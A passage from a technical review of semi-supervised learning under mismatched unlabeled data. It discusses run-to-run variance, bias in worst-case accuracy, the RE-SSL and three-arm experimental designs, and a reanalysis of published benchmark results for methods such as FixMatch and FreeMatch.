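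Training is a second source of random variation, because its outcome depends on which examples have labels, the starting values of new parameters, and the order of the data. The Image-CLEF results happen to show how large this variation is. ImageNet is the labeled collection in two of the tests, one with Caltech-256 as the mismatched collection and one with Pascal VOC. At $t = 0$ there are no mismatched images, so both tests should be the same experiment. The other two collections are also each the labeled collection in two tests.

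Seven of the 14 methods have identical accuracies in all three repeated experiments, either because their runs were exactly reproducible or because Jia and colleagues reused the results. Across the other seven methods, the median difference was 0.5 points, even though each accuracy was an average of three runs. FreeMatch's accuracy with ImageNet, for example, was 91.6% in one test and 87.6% in the other. Differences of a few tenths of a point on Image-CLEF are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

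### What three runs can show

Three runs are enough to detect a large fall in accuracy but not to rank similar methods. If the accuracies of $k$ runs have a standard deviation $s$, a 95% confidence interval extends from the average by

$$\frac{t_{k-1}\, s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

in each direction, where $t_{k-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in $s$ itself.

| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval |
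|---|---|
| 3 | $2.5\,s$ |
| 5 | $1.2\,s$ |
| 10 | $0.7\,s$ |

With three runs and a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 5 points wide. With five runs and the same standard deviation, it is about 2.5 points wide. Three runs also give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, whose true value could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one.

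Variation is greatest when labels are scarce. In Liu and colleagues' results for food photographs, SoftMatch's standard deviation over three runs was 5.2 points with two labels per class and less than 0.1 points with ten. On Semi-Aves with the extra species, TriNoL scored 61.8% and FineSSL 61.3%, but FineSSL's standard deviation was 1.2 points. The 0.5-point difference between the two methods is smaller than its standard error of about 0.7 points.

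Papers should also report what varied between runs, not only how many there were. Each run should draw a new labeled set. If every run uses the same 20 labeled images per class, the results apply only to those images, and a different choice might give a different curve.

### Why worst-case accuracy is biased downward

Because worst-case accuracy (WA) is a minimum, it tends to come from a level where random error lowered the measured accuracy. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 70% at every mismatch level, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The lowest of six measurements will be 68.7% on average. The method then appears to lose 1.3 percentage points in the worst case, even though mismatch has no effect on its accuracy.

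The bias grows with the number of levels, from about 0.8 standard deviations with three levels to 1.3 with six and 1.6 with 11. Testing more levels still helps find a sudden collapse. But two worst-case accuracies are comparable only if they come from the same number of levels and have similar random errors, because a noisy method will look less robust than a stable one with the same true accuracy at every level.

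The lowest gain over the baseline has the same bias. It compares the lowest of six SSL accuracies, any of which random variation could have lowered, with a single baseline accuracy. A lowest gain of −1 point is therefore weak evidence that a method is unsafe.

The bias also depends on whether the experimenter averages the runs before or after finding the minimum. If each run has a standard deviation of 1 point, the minimum of a curve averaged over three runs is about 0.7 points too low. The average of the three runs' separate minimums is 1.3 points too low.

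One way to remove the bias is to find the worst level with half of the runs and measure accuracy at that level with the other half. The second half wasn't used to choose the level, so its errors are as likely to be positive as negative. If the chosen level isn't the true worst one, the result will be somewhat too high.

### Paired runs and intervals for a whole curve

Much of the random variation affects the SSL method and the baseline alike. For example, an unrepresentative set of labeled images makes both of them less accurate. Pairing removes this shared variation. In each run, both models use the same labeled images, the same starting network and the same test images, and the experimenter subtracts one accuracy from the other. Here is an invented example at $t = 1$:

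| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, % | 68.0 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 70.0 |
| SSL, % | 66.5 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 68.5 |
| Difference | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −1.5 |

Treating the two rows as unrelated gives a 95% interval of −6.2 to +3.2 points for the difference, which doesn't show whether SSL is worse. The paired differences give an interval of −1.8 to −1.2 points, so SSL is clearly worse in this example. The differences will vary more in real runs, but pairing requires no extra runs.

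The same idea applies across values of $t$. Within a run, the photographs that are gray at $t = 0.2$ should stay gray at $t = 0.4$, with others added. The change in results between the two levels then reflects the additional gray photographs rather than a new random selection.

Claims about the whole curve require wider intervals than a separate 95% interval at each of six levels. If the errors were independent, at least one of the six 95% intervals would miss the true value 26% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% error rate by six, which makes each interval about 1.75 times as wide with five runs. A method is then demonstrably unsafe if any of the wider intervals for its gain lies entirely below zero.

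Showing that a method is safe requires a different test. An interval from −4 to +3 points is consistent with a serious loss, even though it doesn't show that SSL is worse than the baseline. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, such as 1 point, and check that the interval stays above −1 at all six levels. This test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the method has to pass at every level.

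The experimenter can average the accuracy gain over the curve within each run, then compute one confidence interval from those averages. This is simpler than combining six intervals and accounts for errors that the levels share.

If paired differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, about ten runs give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point loss at a single level. Ten runs at each of the six levels would mean 60 training runs per method instead of 18. An experimenter without enough compute for that could do three runs at every level to find the shape of the curve, then use the remaining compute for new runs at $t = 0$ and at the level that looks worst.

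## Separating the harm of bad unlabeled data from the loss of good data

In a share design with an unlabeled set of fixed size, raising the mismatch level adds mismatched examples and removes matched ones. Suppose a classifier for foxes and wolves is always trained with 1,000 unlabeled photographs. At $t = 0$, they all show foxes or wolves. At $t = 0.4$, 400 show badgers and only 600 show foxes or wolves. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the added badger photographs, the loss of 400 fox and wolf photographs, or both.

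Rundong He and colleagues raised this objection in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025). They point out that on CIFAR-10, an unseen-class share of 0.6 removes 60% of the images from seen classes. They argue that earlier experiments therefore didn't establish that unseen classes harm SSL. Below, "good" data means unlabeled data that match the labeled data, and "bad" data means unlabeled data that don't, even when the bad data help.

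Fixed pools are common in this research. *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning* (Han, Ye and Zhan, 2022) kept the pool at 20,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images and varied the fraction that showed vehicles instead of animals. Pseudo Label became less accurate as that fraction grew. Rundong He's earlier method, from *Safe-Student for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning with Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (2022), also used a fixed pool. The example command in its code sets 2,400 labeled and 20,000 unlabeled images.

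### The causal diagram and the RE-SSL design

He and colleagues present the problem as a causal diagram. Three sets of data affect the accuracy on seen classes: the labeled data $D_L$, the seen-class unlabeled data $D_U^S$ and the unseen-class unlabeled data $D_U^U$. In the older design, a dashed line also connects the two unlabeled sets, because their sizes must add up to a constant:

$$|D_U^S| + |D_U^U| = n_u$$

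The experimenter's choice of $t$ determines how much good and bad data the unlabeled set contains. Bad data increases as good data decreases, so we can't tell from the experiment which change caused a fall in accuracy.

Their alternative, RE-SSL, removes the constraint on the total. It uses two separate ratios:

$$r_s = \frac{|D_U^S|}{|D_B^S|} \qquad r_u = \frac{|D_U^U|}{|D_B^U|}$$

Here $D_B^S$ is the set of all available images of seen classes, and $D_B^U$ is the set of all available images of unseen classes. The experimenter fixes $r_s$ and raises $r_u$ from 0 to 1, so the pool grows while the good data stay the same. From here on, $r$ means $r_u$.

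For CIFAR-10, the first five classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) are seen and the other five are unseen, with 25,000 training images on each side. The GitHub user rundohe, in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on SSL Model*, published the code, which sets the seen-class ratio to 0.2. The unlabeled pools should therefore look like this:

| $r$ | Seen-class images | Unseen-class images | Unseen share of the pool |
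|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 12,500 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 83% |

$r$ differs from the mismatch level $t$ of a share design, because half of the pool is already bad at $r = 0.2$ and a sixth is still good at $r = 1$.

Su and colleagues used this approach in 2021, before it had its current name, when they added 800 bird species but kept the matching images. Later work by He and colleagues applied it to 15 SSL methods at seven levels, with 100 labels on CIFAR-10 and three runs per level.

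### Five measures of the curve

He and colleagues summarize each curve with five numbers. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy at level $r_i$, $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{r}$ their averages, and $d_i = (a_{i+1} - a_i)/(r_{i+1} - r_i)$ the rate of change between neighboring levels.

| Measure | Calculation | Pseudo Label on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression slope | $\sum (r_i - \bar{r})(a_i - \bar{a}) \,/ \sum (r_i - \bar{r})^2$ | −0.020 |
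| Global magnitude (GM) | $\sum \lvert a_i - \bar{a} \rvert$ | 0.038 |
| Worst-case adjacent discrepancy (WAD) | Smallest $d_i$ | −0.045 |
| Best-case adjacent discrepancy (BAD) | Largest $d_i$ | 0 |
| Share of non-decreasing steps | Fraction of steps with $d_i \ge 0$ | 0.333 |

The values for Pseudo Label come from these accuracies:

| $r$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
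| Accuracy | 0.677 | 0.668 | 0.664 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.654 |
| Distance from the average, 0.6633 | 0.0137 | 0.0047 | 0.0007 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0093 |
| Change to the next level, $d_i$ | −0.045 | −0.020 | −0.040 | 0 | 0 | −0.030 | |

The slope is −0.0143 / 0.70 = −0.020. The global magnitude is the sum of the distances in the middle row, 0.038. Two of the six steps do not go down, so the share of non-decreasing steps is 2/6. The published formula divides by the number of levels, which is seven here, but the published values were calculated by dividing by six.

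Global magnitude depends on how many levels the experimenter tests. He and colleagues write it as an integral from 0 to 1, but they calculate it by summing the values at the tested levels. For Pseudo Label, the sum is 0.038, while the integral would be about 0.005. Also testing the midpoint of every step would raise the sum to 0.064 but hardly change the integral, assuming each new accuracy fell exactly between its neighbors.

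One of the main conclusions of He et al. is that SSL is more sensitive to the number of unseen-class images than to the number of unseen classes they come from. They base this on average global magnitudes of 0.170 and 0.097, but the first adds up seven levels and the second adds up five. Per level, the values are 0.024 and 0.019, so the first is 25% larger than the second rather than 75% larger.

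The two adjacent discrepancies are sensitive to noise, particularly around $r = 0.5$, where the levels are only 0.1 apart. On CIFAR-10, CAFA's best-case value of 0.130 and worst-case value of −0.120 both come from a single accuracy of 0.653 at $r = 0.5$, compared with 0.640 and 0.641 at the levels on either side. The standard deviations at these levels are 0.010 to 0.015, so the higher accuracy at $r = 0.5$ is probably due to chance.

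The definition of local robustness contains a reversed inequality. An algorithm should count as robust if its worst change is no steeper than some limit $\delta_w$, which requires $\mathrm{WAD} \ge \delta_w$, but the published condition is $\mathrm{WAD} \le \delta_w$. Under the published condition with a limit of −0.1, FreeMatch would pass with a WAD of −0.825 and ICT would fail with −0.010. The direction is correct in an appendix table, where a larger WAD means better robustness.

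He and colleagues also mix up the measures when they discuss the results. They credit FlexMatch with best-case values of 0.166 on CIFAR-10 and 0.208 on CIFAR-100, but these are its global magnitudes. Its best-case values are 0.020 and 0.050. They also name FlexMatch as one of the two most stable methods in both the worst and best cases. But on CIFAR-10, nine of the other 14 methods had a milder worst step than FlexMatch, which lost 13 points between $r = 0$ and $r = 1$.

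### Accuracy when the good data stay the same

Bad unlabeled data can still reduce accuracy when the good data is held constant. On CIFAR-10, 13 of the 15 methods were less accurate at $r = 1$ than at $r = 0$, and six ended below the supervised-only baseline.

| Method | CIFAR-10, $r = 0$ | CIFAR-10, $r = 1$ | CIFAR-100, $r = 0$ | CIFAR-100, $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised-only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
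| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 35.4 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 17.6 |
| SoftMatch | 76.4 | 60.7 | 45.5 | 40.8 |
| MTCF | 77.2 | 69.2 | 24.8 | 22.2 |
| Pseudo Label | 67.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| UDA | 64.5 | 55.2 | 38.0 | 39.6 |
| ICT | 61.8 | 62.1 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

FreeMatch's 32-point drop on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 2 points at $r = 0$ and 4 at $r = 1$. A loss of good images can't explain the drop, because the pool contained the same number of them throughout.

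Adding images from unseen classes sometimes raises accuracy. UDA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 38.0% to 39.6% as the number of unseen-class images increased. When He and colleagues added 5,000 MNIST images of a single handwritten digit to FixMatch's CIFAR-10 pool, its accuracy rose from 61.2% to between 68.9% and 70.4%, depending on the digit.

Most other methods did worse with the digits than with the unseen CIFAR-10 classes, although the global magnitudes don't show this. FlexMatch scored 77.0% without bad data, 71.5% with 5,000 images from five unseen CIFAR-10 classes, and 61.4% with 5,000 images of five digits, so its accuracy fell almost three times as much with the digits. But its global magnitude is 0.120 for the CIFAR-10 classes and only 0.013 for the digits. The calculation leaves out the accuracy without bad data, so it measures only how much accuracy changes between pools with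 one, two and five unseen classes. The accuracies contradict what He and colleagues infer from such values, that more distant classes have less impact.

### Do unseen classes have to hurt?

One good example is enough to show that unseen classes don't *necessarily* harm SSL, so the claim can be true even if they harm it in most cases. Several of the paper's examples are weaker than they look.

UASD and ICT kept the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 whatever unlabeled data He and colleagues added, but they were within half a point of the supervised-only baseline, so they had little or no gain to lose. UDA improved on CIFAR-100 but stayed below the baseline at every level, so training on the labels alone would still have been better.

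FixMatch gains a lot from the digits, but its starting accuracy of 61.2% is suspicziously low. It is slightly below the baseline and about 15 points below FlexMatch and SoftMatch, which both build on FixMatch. The digits may have compensated for a poor training setup. FixMatch is also missing from the tables of standard deviations, so readers can't tell how much its accuracy varied between runs.

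Stronger evidence comes from experiments with no good unlabeled data. *Exploration and Exploitation of Unlabeled Data for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* trained FixMatch to recognize ten classes of CIFAR-100, using 25 labeled images per class and unlabeled images only from the other 90 classes. FixMatch reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 47.3% from the labeled images alone. In a second test, unlabeled photographs from CIFAR-100 raised its accuracy on SVHN digits from 24.6% to 43.4%. With so few labels, the network could probably learn general visual features, such as edges and shapes, from almost any images.

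Unseen-class data can also harm a model when there are no good unlabeled data to lose. Han and colleagues trained Pseudo Label on 400 labeled images of each of six animals and an unlabeled set containing only vehicles. Its accuracy on the animals, calculated from their table of predictions, was 72.9%, compared with 76.2% for training on the labeled images alone. The model put 3,951 of 4,000 test vehicles into the same animal class, along with 14% of the animals from the other five classes. Han and colleagues attribute the damage to wrong pseudo-labels accumulating in one class, with no labeled vehicles to correct them.

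They then trained on the same vehicles with other labels. When each kind of vehicle had its true label, as an extra class, accuracy on the animals rose to 79.3%. When each kind of vehicle shared a label with a different animal, accuracy was 76.0%, almost the same as without the vehicles. On CIFAR-100, however, sharing labels lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 50.5%. The images contained useful information, but whether they helped depended on the labels they were given in training.

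### What else changes when the pool grows

RE-SSL removes one confound but introduces another, the size of the unlabeled pool. As $r$ rises from 0 to 1, the pool grows from 5,000 to 30,000 images, which affects how training uses the good images.

Suppose each training step uses a random batch of 60 unlabeled images. At $r = 0$ all 60 are good, at $r = 0.2$ about 30 are, and at $r = 1$ about 10 are. If the number of steps is fixed, the model processes each good image a sixth as often at $r = 1$ as at $r = 0$. If training instead goes through the whole pool a fixed number of times, each good image appears the same number of times at both values of $r$, but the number of steps grows sixfold, so the model also trains six times as long on its labeled images. Either way, raising $r$ changes something other than the amount of bad data.

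An experiment in *Exploration and Exploitation of Unlabeled Data for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* shows how much this can matter. The task was to classify 20 kinds of object in photographs from DomainNet, a large image collection, with 25 labeled images per class. The researchers kept the good images the same and treated 50,000 images of other objects in three ways.

| Treatment of the bad images | FixMatch accuracy, % |
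|---|---|
| Left out of the pool | 60.7 |
| In the pool, with zero weight in the loss | 54.3 |
| In the pool, with normal weight | 49.7 |

Adding the bad images lowered performance by 11.0 points. Performance still fell by 6.4 points when the bad images had no weight in the loss, so their pseudo-labels could not affect training. The researchers attribute this part of the drop to having fewer good images in each batch. The other 4.6 points came from training on the bad images' pseudo-labels.

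Batch normalization may also explain some of the 6.4 points. This common network component rescales features using the mean and variance of the current batch, and an image with zero weight still affects these statistics if it passes through the network with the others. *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data* (Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2020) showed the effect on the two-crescent dataset often used to illustrate SSL. Foreign points close to the decision boundary moved it substantially even without batch normalization, but distant ones did so only with it. This could be one reason why MNIST digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, harmed FlexMatch so much.

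He and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the number of unseen-class images constant and varying the number of good ones. They don't report the constant number, but it was almost certainly 5,000, because the results at $r_s = 0.2$ nearly match the main experiment at $r = 0.2$. Reducing the good images from about 25,000 to 5,000 lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points across the 15 methods. Removing the remaining 5,000 lowered it by another 6.0 points. In a fixed pool of this size, the loss of good data would therefore matter most between $t = 0.8$ and $t = 1$.

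### A three-arm design

An experimenter can measure both effects by training each method on three unlabeled sets at every mismatch level. For a pool of $n$ examples:

- The full arm has $n$ good examples.
- The reduced arm has $(1-t)\,n$ good examples and no bad ones.
- The mixed arm has the same $(1-t)\,n$ good examples and $t\,n$ bad ones.

The usual fixed-pool experiment compares only the full and mixed arms. The reduced arm divides that difference into two parts:

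$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{mixed}} = \underbrace{(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{reduced}})}_{\text{loss of good data}} + \underbrace{(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{reduced}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{mixed}})}_{\text{harm of bad data}}$$

If the last term is negative, the bad data helped.

At $t = 1$ the reduced arm has no unlabeled data left, so it is the supervised-only baseline. We can therefore apply the design to published results from He and colleagues. Their main experiment includes a pool of 5,000 good images, and their reverse experiment includes a pool that appears to contain 5,000 bad ones. The table gives accuracies in percent and effects in percentage points.

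| Method | Full: 5,000 good | Reduced: none | Mixed: 5,000 bad | Effect of losing good data | Effect of adding bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 61.7 | 48.8 | −14.3 | −12.9 |
| SoftMatch | 76.4 | 61.7 | 59.6 | −14.7 | −2.1 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 61.7 | 62.6 | −15.3 | +0.9 |
| Pseudo Label | 67.7 | 61.7 | 65.3 | −6.0 | +3.6 |
| MTCF | 77.2 | 61.7 | 68.9 | −15.5 | +7.2 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 61.7 | 41.9 | +0.5 | −19.8 |

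The loss of good images accounts for all of FlexMatch's 14-point drop, but a fixed-pool curve would make unseen classes look very harmful to it. FreeMatch lost almost twice as much, and the bad images caused about half of that loss. These results support He and colleagues' objection better than most of the examples they emphasize.

The gains for Pseudo Label and MTCF may not all come from the bad images, though. An SSL method often differs from the baseline in other ways, such as blending its labeled images or distorting them more. A stricter reduced arm at $t = 1$ would run the same SSL method with the labeled images, without their labels, as its unlabeled set.

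Batches should have the same proportions as the pools. Suppose the full arm has 1,000 good photographs and uses 100 in each batch. At $t = 0.4$, the reduced arm should use 60 of its 600 per batch, and the mixed arm should use the same 60 plus 40 bad ones. With the same number of steps, the model then processes each good photograph equally often in all three arms. Every arm should also divide its summed unlabeled loss by 100. If the reduced arm divided by 60, each of its good photographs would count for more than in the mixed arm.

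The three-arm design requires moderately more training than a fixed-pool experiment, which needs six unlabeled sets for six levels. It adds a reduced arm at $t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6$ and $0.8$, for a total of ten sets, since the baseline already covers $t = 1$. With three runs per set, each method needs 30 training runs instead of 18.

Which difference matters depends on the decision a user has to make:

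| Decision | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Use the pool, or train on the labels alone? | Mixed arm with supervised-only baseline |
| Is it worth removing the bad examples? | Mixed arm with reduced arm |
| Is it worth collecting good examples to replace them? | Mixed arm with full arm |
| Add doubtful data to a pool that is already good? | Full arm with full arm plus bad data |

RE-SSL answers the last question. A fixed pool is closer to the situation of a user who has already collected the data and doesn't know how many examples are bad, and He and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this makes it practical. The fixed-pool curve correctly measures how accurate the model will be, but it doesn't show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from adding bad data and how much from losing good data.

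### Gray images and data from other sources

The same problem affects tests of feature mismatch. In Jia and colleagues' grayscale test on CIFAR-10, SoftMatch lost 20.8 points and ended 2.0 points below the baseline. By the calculation above, losing the color images accounts for 18.8 of those points and the gray images for only 2.0. Pseudo Label stayed at least 4.2 points above the baseline, so even an all-gray unlabeled set was better for it than no unlabeled data.

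A gray photograph of a fox still shows a fox, so adding it to a pool could easily help. If the full and mixed arms use the same photographs, the difference between them measures only the harm from losing color. The difference between the mixed and reduced arms indicates whether a gray photograph is better than none.

A severity design needs only two arms and a baseline. For example, when every unlabeled row in a table has missing features, no good rows remain at any severity level above zero, so the reduced arm is the supervised-only model.

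To study distribution mismatch, researchers often replace the whole unlabeled pool at once. *Exploring the Boundaries of Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) reports that, with 250 labeled faces per expression, FixMatch's accuracy on the FER-13 dataset was 62.2% when the unlabeled faces came from FER-13 and 57.4% when they came from another dataset, AffectNet. We can't tell from these two numbers whether the AffectNet faces did any harm, because we also need the accuracy from training on the labeled faces alone. If that were 55%, the AffectNet faces helped, though less than the FER-13 ones, whereas if it were 60%, they lowered accuracy.

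Theory also gives a reason to expect slightly different data to help. Saberi and Movasaghinia (2023), in *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, analyze two classes that each form a bell-shaped cluster in $d$ dimensions. With $m$ labeled examples and no unlabeled ones, the known bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$. They prove that unlabeled examples from a slightly shifted distribution can narrow this gap. The result requires the classes to form clusters and the shift to be small, so it doesn't cover a pool of faces that differ from the labeled ones in many ways.

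The three-arm design is also useful when a curve is flat, as many of the Image-CLEF curves nearly are. A flat curve could mean that foreign images are as useful as matching ones, or that the method makes no use of unlabeled images. If the reduced arm is less accurate than the other two, the foreign images are making up for the missing matching ones. If all three arms are equally accurate, the unlabeled images don't matter. Image-CLEF's test set is too small for this comparison, but IMDB/Amazon's is large enough. At $t = 0.4$, an experimenter could train on 14,970 unlabeled film reviews, with and without 9,980 product reviews, and compare both results with those from 24,950 film reviews.

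## What the evaluations found under feature and distribution mismatch

Jia and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of how SSL copes with mismatched data. It covers 20 SSL methods and nine datasets, with three runs at each of six mismatch levels. Fourteen of the methods use deep learning. The other six are older statistical methods, which the researchers ran only on tables:

- SSGMM models each class as a bell-shaped cluster.
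- TSVM looks for a boundary that leaves a wide gap between the classes.
- Label Propagation and Label Spreading pass labels along a graph that connects similar rows.
- Tri-Training uses the disagreements between three models to label data.
- Assemble adds models one at a time, each concentrating on the rows that the earlier ones handled badly.

Jia and colleagues conclude that SSL is less robust to missing features and unseen classes than to distribution mismatch, and that methods with a confidence threshold are fragile. They also conclude that methods designed for mismatched data aren't reliably more robust, and that statistical methods often beat deep ones on tabular data. Only the conclusion about methods designed for mismatched data is well supported by the published numbers.

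### Results under distribution mismatch

On the letter dataset, the unlabeled rows lie progressively farther from the center of their class. FixMatch and Fix-A-Step were the most accurate methods at $t = 0$, but both fell below the supervised-only baseline, a neural network for tables called FT-Transformer.

| Method | Acc(0), % | Lowest accuracy, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training | 72.5 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
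| UASD | 70.2 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| UDA | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Pi-Model | 69.8 | 67.3 | 68.3 |
| Fix-A-Step | 73.9 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Supervised-only | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| FixMatch | 73.9 | 58.8 | 64.4 |
| FreeMatch | 62.9 | 40.6 | 47.4 |
| MTCF | 61.2 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

Six methods stayed above the baseline at every level: the top four in the table, Mean Teacher and ICT. But the curves for UDA, Mean Teacher and ICT were flat, and UASD's was nearly flat. If these four gained little from the unlabeled data, their lead of 2 to 4 points must come from something else, such as the random noise they add during training. Virtual adversarial training and Pi-Model are better examples of robustness, because their accuracy changed with the unlabeled data but stayed above the baseline.

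The curves for Image-CLEF are much flatter. Over its six pairs of image collections, the average difference between accuracy on matching data and accuracy over all levels was 5.4 points for FreeMatch and 0.6 points for the other 13 methods.

| Labeled images | Mismatched images | Supervised-only, % | Pseudo Label, average, % | FixMatch, average, % | FreeMatch, average, % | FreeMatch, lowest, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
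| ImageNet | Caltech-256 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 83.2 |
| ImageNet | Pascal VOC | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 82.4 |
| Caltech-256 | ImageNet | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 89.6 | 80.0 |
| Caltech-256 | Pascal VOC | 94.5 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 87.6 | 77.7 |
| Pascal VOC | Caltech-256 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 69.8 | 63.4 | 54.5 |
| Pascal VOC | ImageNet | 73.2 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 65.9 | 63.3 |

These flat curves are weak evidence that SSL tolerates a change of image collection, because there was almost no gain for the change to reduce. Even when all the unlabeled images matched, no method beat the baseline by more than 2 points, and none beat it at all when the labeled images came from Pascal VOC.

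The results for film and product reviews (IMDB/Amazon) are too erratic to interpret. The baseline scored 57.1%, only 7 points better than guessing, and seven of the nine SSL methods scored below it even when all the unlabeled reviews were about films. All nine fell below it at some level. The average change in accuracy from one level to the next ranged from 1.9 points for SoftMatch to 9.6 points for Mean Teacher, with no consistent direction. Training seems to have been unstable for reasons unrelated to mismatch, so Pseudo Label's average of 63.4% over all levels isn't clear evidence that product reviews help.

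### Results under feature mismatch

In the AG News test, shortened news stories did little harm, and several methods benefited from them.

| Method | Acc(0), % | Lowest accuracy, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeMatch | 87.2 | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| SoftMatch | 88.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| FixMatch | 88.0 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| Pi-Model | 87.0 | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| Pseudo Label | 84.7 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| FlexMatch | 87.7 | 81.0 | 84.8 |
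| UDA | 86.2 | 80.2 | 84.4 |
| Supervised-only | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

FreeMatch's lowest accuracy across the levels was 2.4 points above the baseline. The levels include $t = 1$, where every unlabeled story has lost half of its words, so training with damaged stories was still better than training without any unlabeled stories. This is the best support in these tests for another claim by Jia and colleagues, that mismatched data can help.

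Gray images were more harmful. On CIFAR-10, SoftMatch went from the highest accuracy to below the baseline. On CIFAR-100, the baseline was 36.8%, and only eight of the 14 methods beat it with matching images. FreeMatch had the best average, 38.2%, but fell to 32.7% at its lowest. Fix-A-Step dropped from 39.4% to 16.1%. Only Pseudo Label stayed above the baseline throughout, by as little as 0.1 points.

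On the letter dataset with missing features, 11 of the 14 deep methods had a higher average accuracy than the baseline's 49.0%, and eight stayed above it at every level. The accuracy of three of these eight (UDA, Mean Teacher and ICT) again did not change at all across levels. FreeMatch and MTCF had their lowest accuracies, 40.9% and 27.8%, when no features were missing. A method that does worst on complete data probably has a problem with its settings, so its improvement when features are missing doesn't mean that missing features helped.

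### Whether feature mismatch is worse than distribution mismatch

Jia and colleagues rank the three kinds of mismatch by their average expected gaps, although equal values of $t$ don't represent equal amounts of mismatch. The averages are also hard to reproduce and depend heavily on which datasets they include. The table gives expected gaps in percentage points. All rows except the first are recalculated from the published accuracies.

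| | Distribution | Feature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| All methods and tests | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 14 deep methods on iris, wine and letter | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| The same, with improvements counted as zero | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The recalculated average for feature mismatch is much higher than the published one, so Jia and colleagues must have left out some results or weighted them differently. The full results would strengthen their case, with a gap of 1.0 to 1.3 points between distribution mismatch and the other two kinds of mismatch.

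But this compares different datasets. Six of the ten distribution tests use Image-CLEF, where SSL gained almost nothing from matching data, while the feature and label tests include CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where some methods gained a lot. Only iris, wine and letter appear in all three kinds of test. On these, the deep methods lost about the same amount under each kind of mismatch. If improvements count as zero, distribution mismatch did slightly more harm than missing features.

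On the letter dataset alone, the expected gap of the deep methods was 5.1 points for distribution mismatch and 2.7 points for each of the other kinds. This result deserves more weight than those on iris and wine, because letter has thousands of test rows while iris and wine have fewer than 100. Distribution mismatch can therefore be the most harmful kind, though perhaps only because rows at the edge of their class make an unusually hard test.

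Jia and colleagues also argue that missing features and missing classes are each a more extreme form of distribution mismatch. Both can be described as distribution shifts, but they aren't necessarily larger than other shifts. For example, a gray photograph of a fox may be closer to the labeled color photographs than a cartoon fox is.

### Are confidence thresholds to blame?

The published average expected gaps for FixMatch, FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch are 5.5 to 6.7 points, compared with 0.8 for Pseudo Label and 2.0 for UDA. Jia and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a threshold that limits training to the unlabeled examples the model is most confident about. Those examples may be too similar to one another to represent the data.

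The threshold alone can't explain the difference. Pseudo Label uses the same 0.95 threshold as FixMatch and is among the most robust methods, while SoftMatch has no cutoff and is one of the least robust. The published gaps also appear to cover only the CIFAR datasets. On AG News, FreeMatch, SoftMatch and FixMatch were the three best methods on average and stayed above the baseline at every level, whereas UDA fell 4 points below it.

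The results for all four methods on CIFAR fit the simpler explanation given earlier for SoftMatch, that it gained more from matching images and so had more to lose. An experimenter could test the threshold's effect directly by running FixMatch with and without it at every mismatch level and changing nothing else.

FreeMatch may have done poorly on tables and Image-CLEF because its threshold stayed too low for much of the training and let in many wrong pseudo-labels. It sets the threshold from a running average of the model's confidence, which starts low and rises during training. In these experiments, each training step replaced only 0.1% of the average, so the starting value still had a weight of $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$ after the 1,000 steps of the tabular tests and 14% after the 2,000 steps of Image-CLEF.

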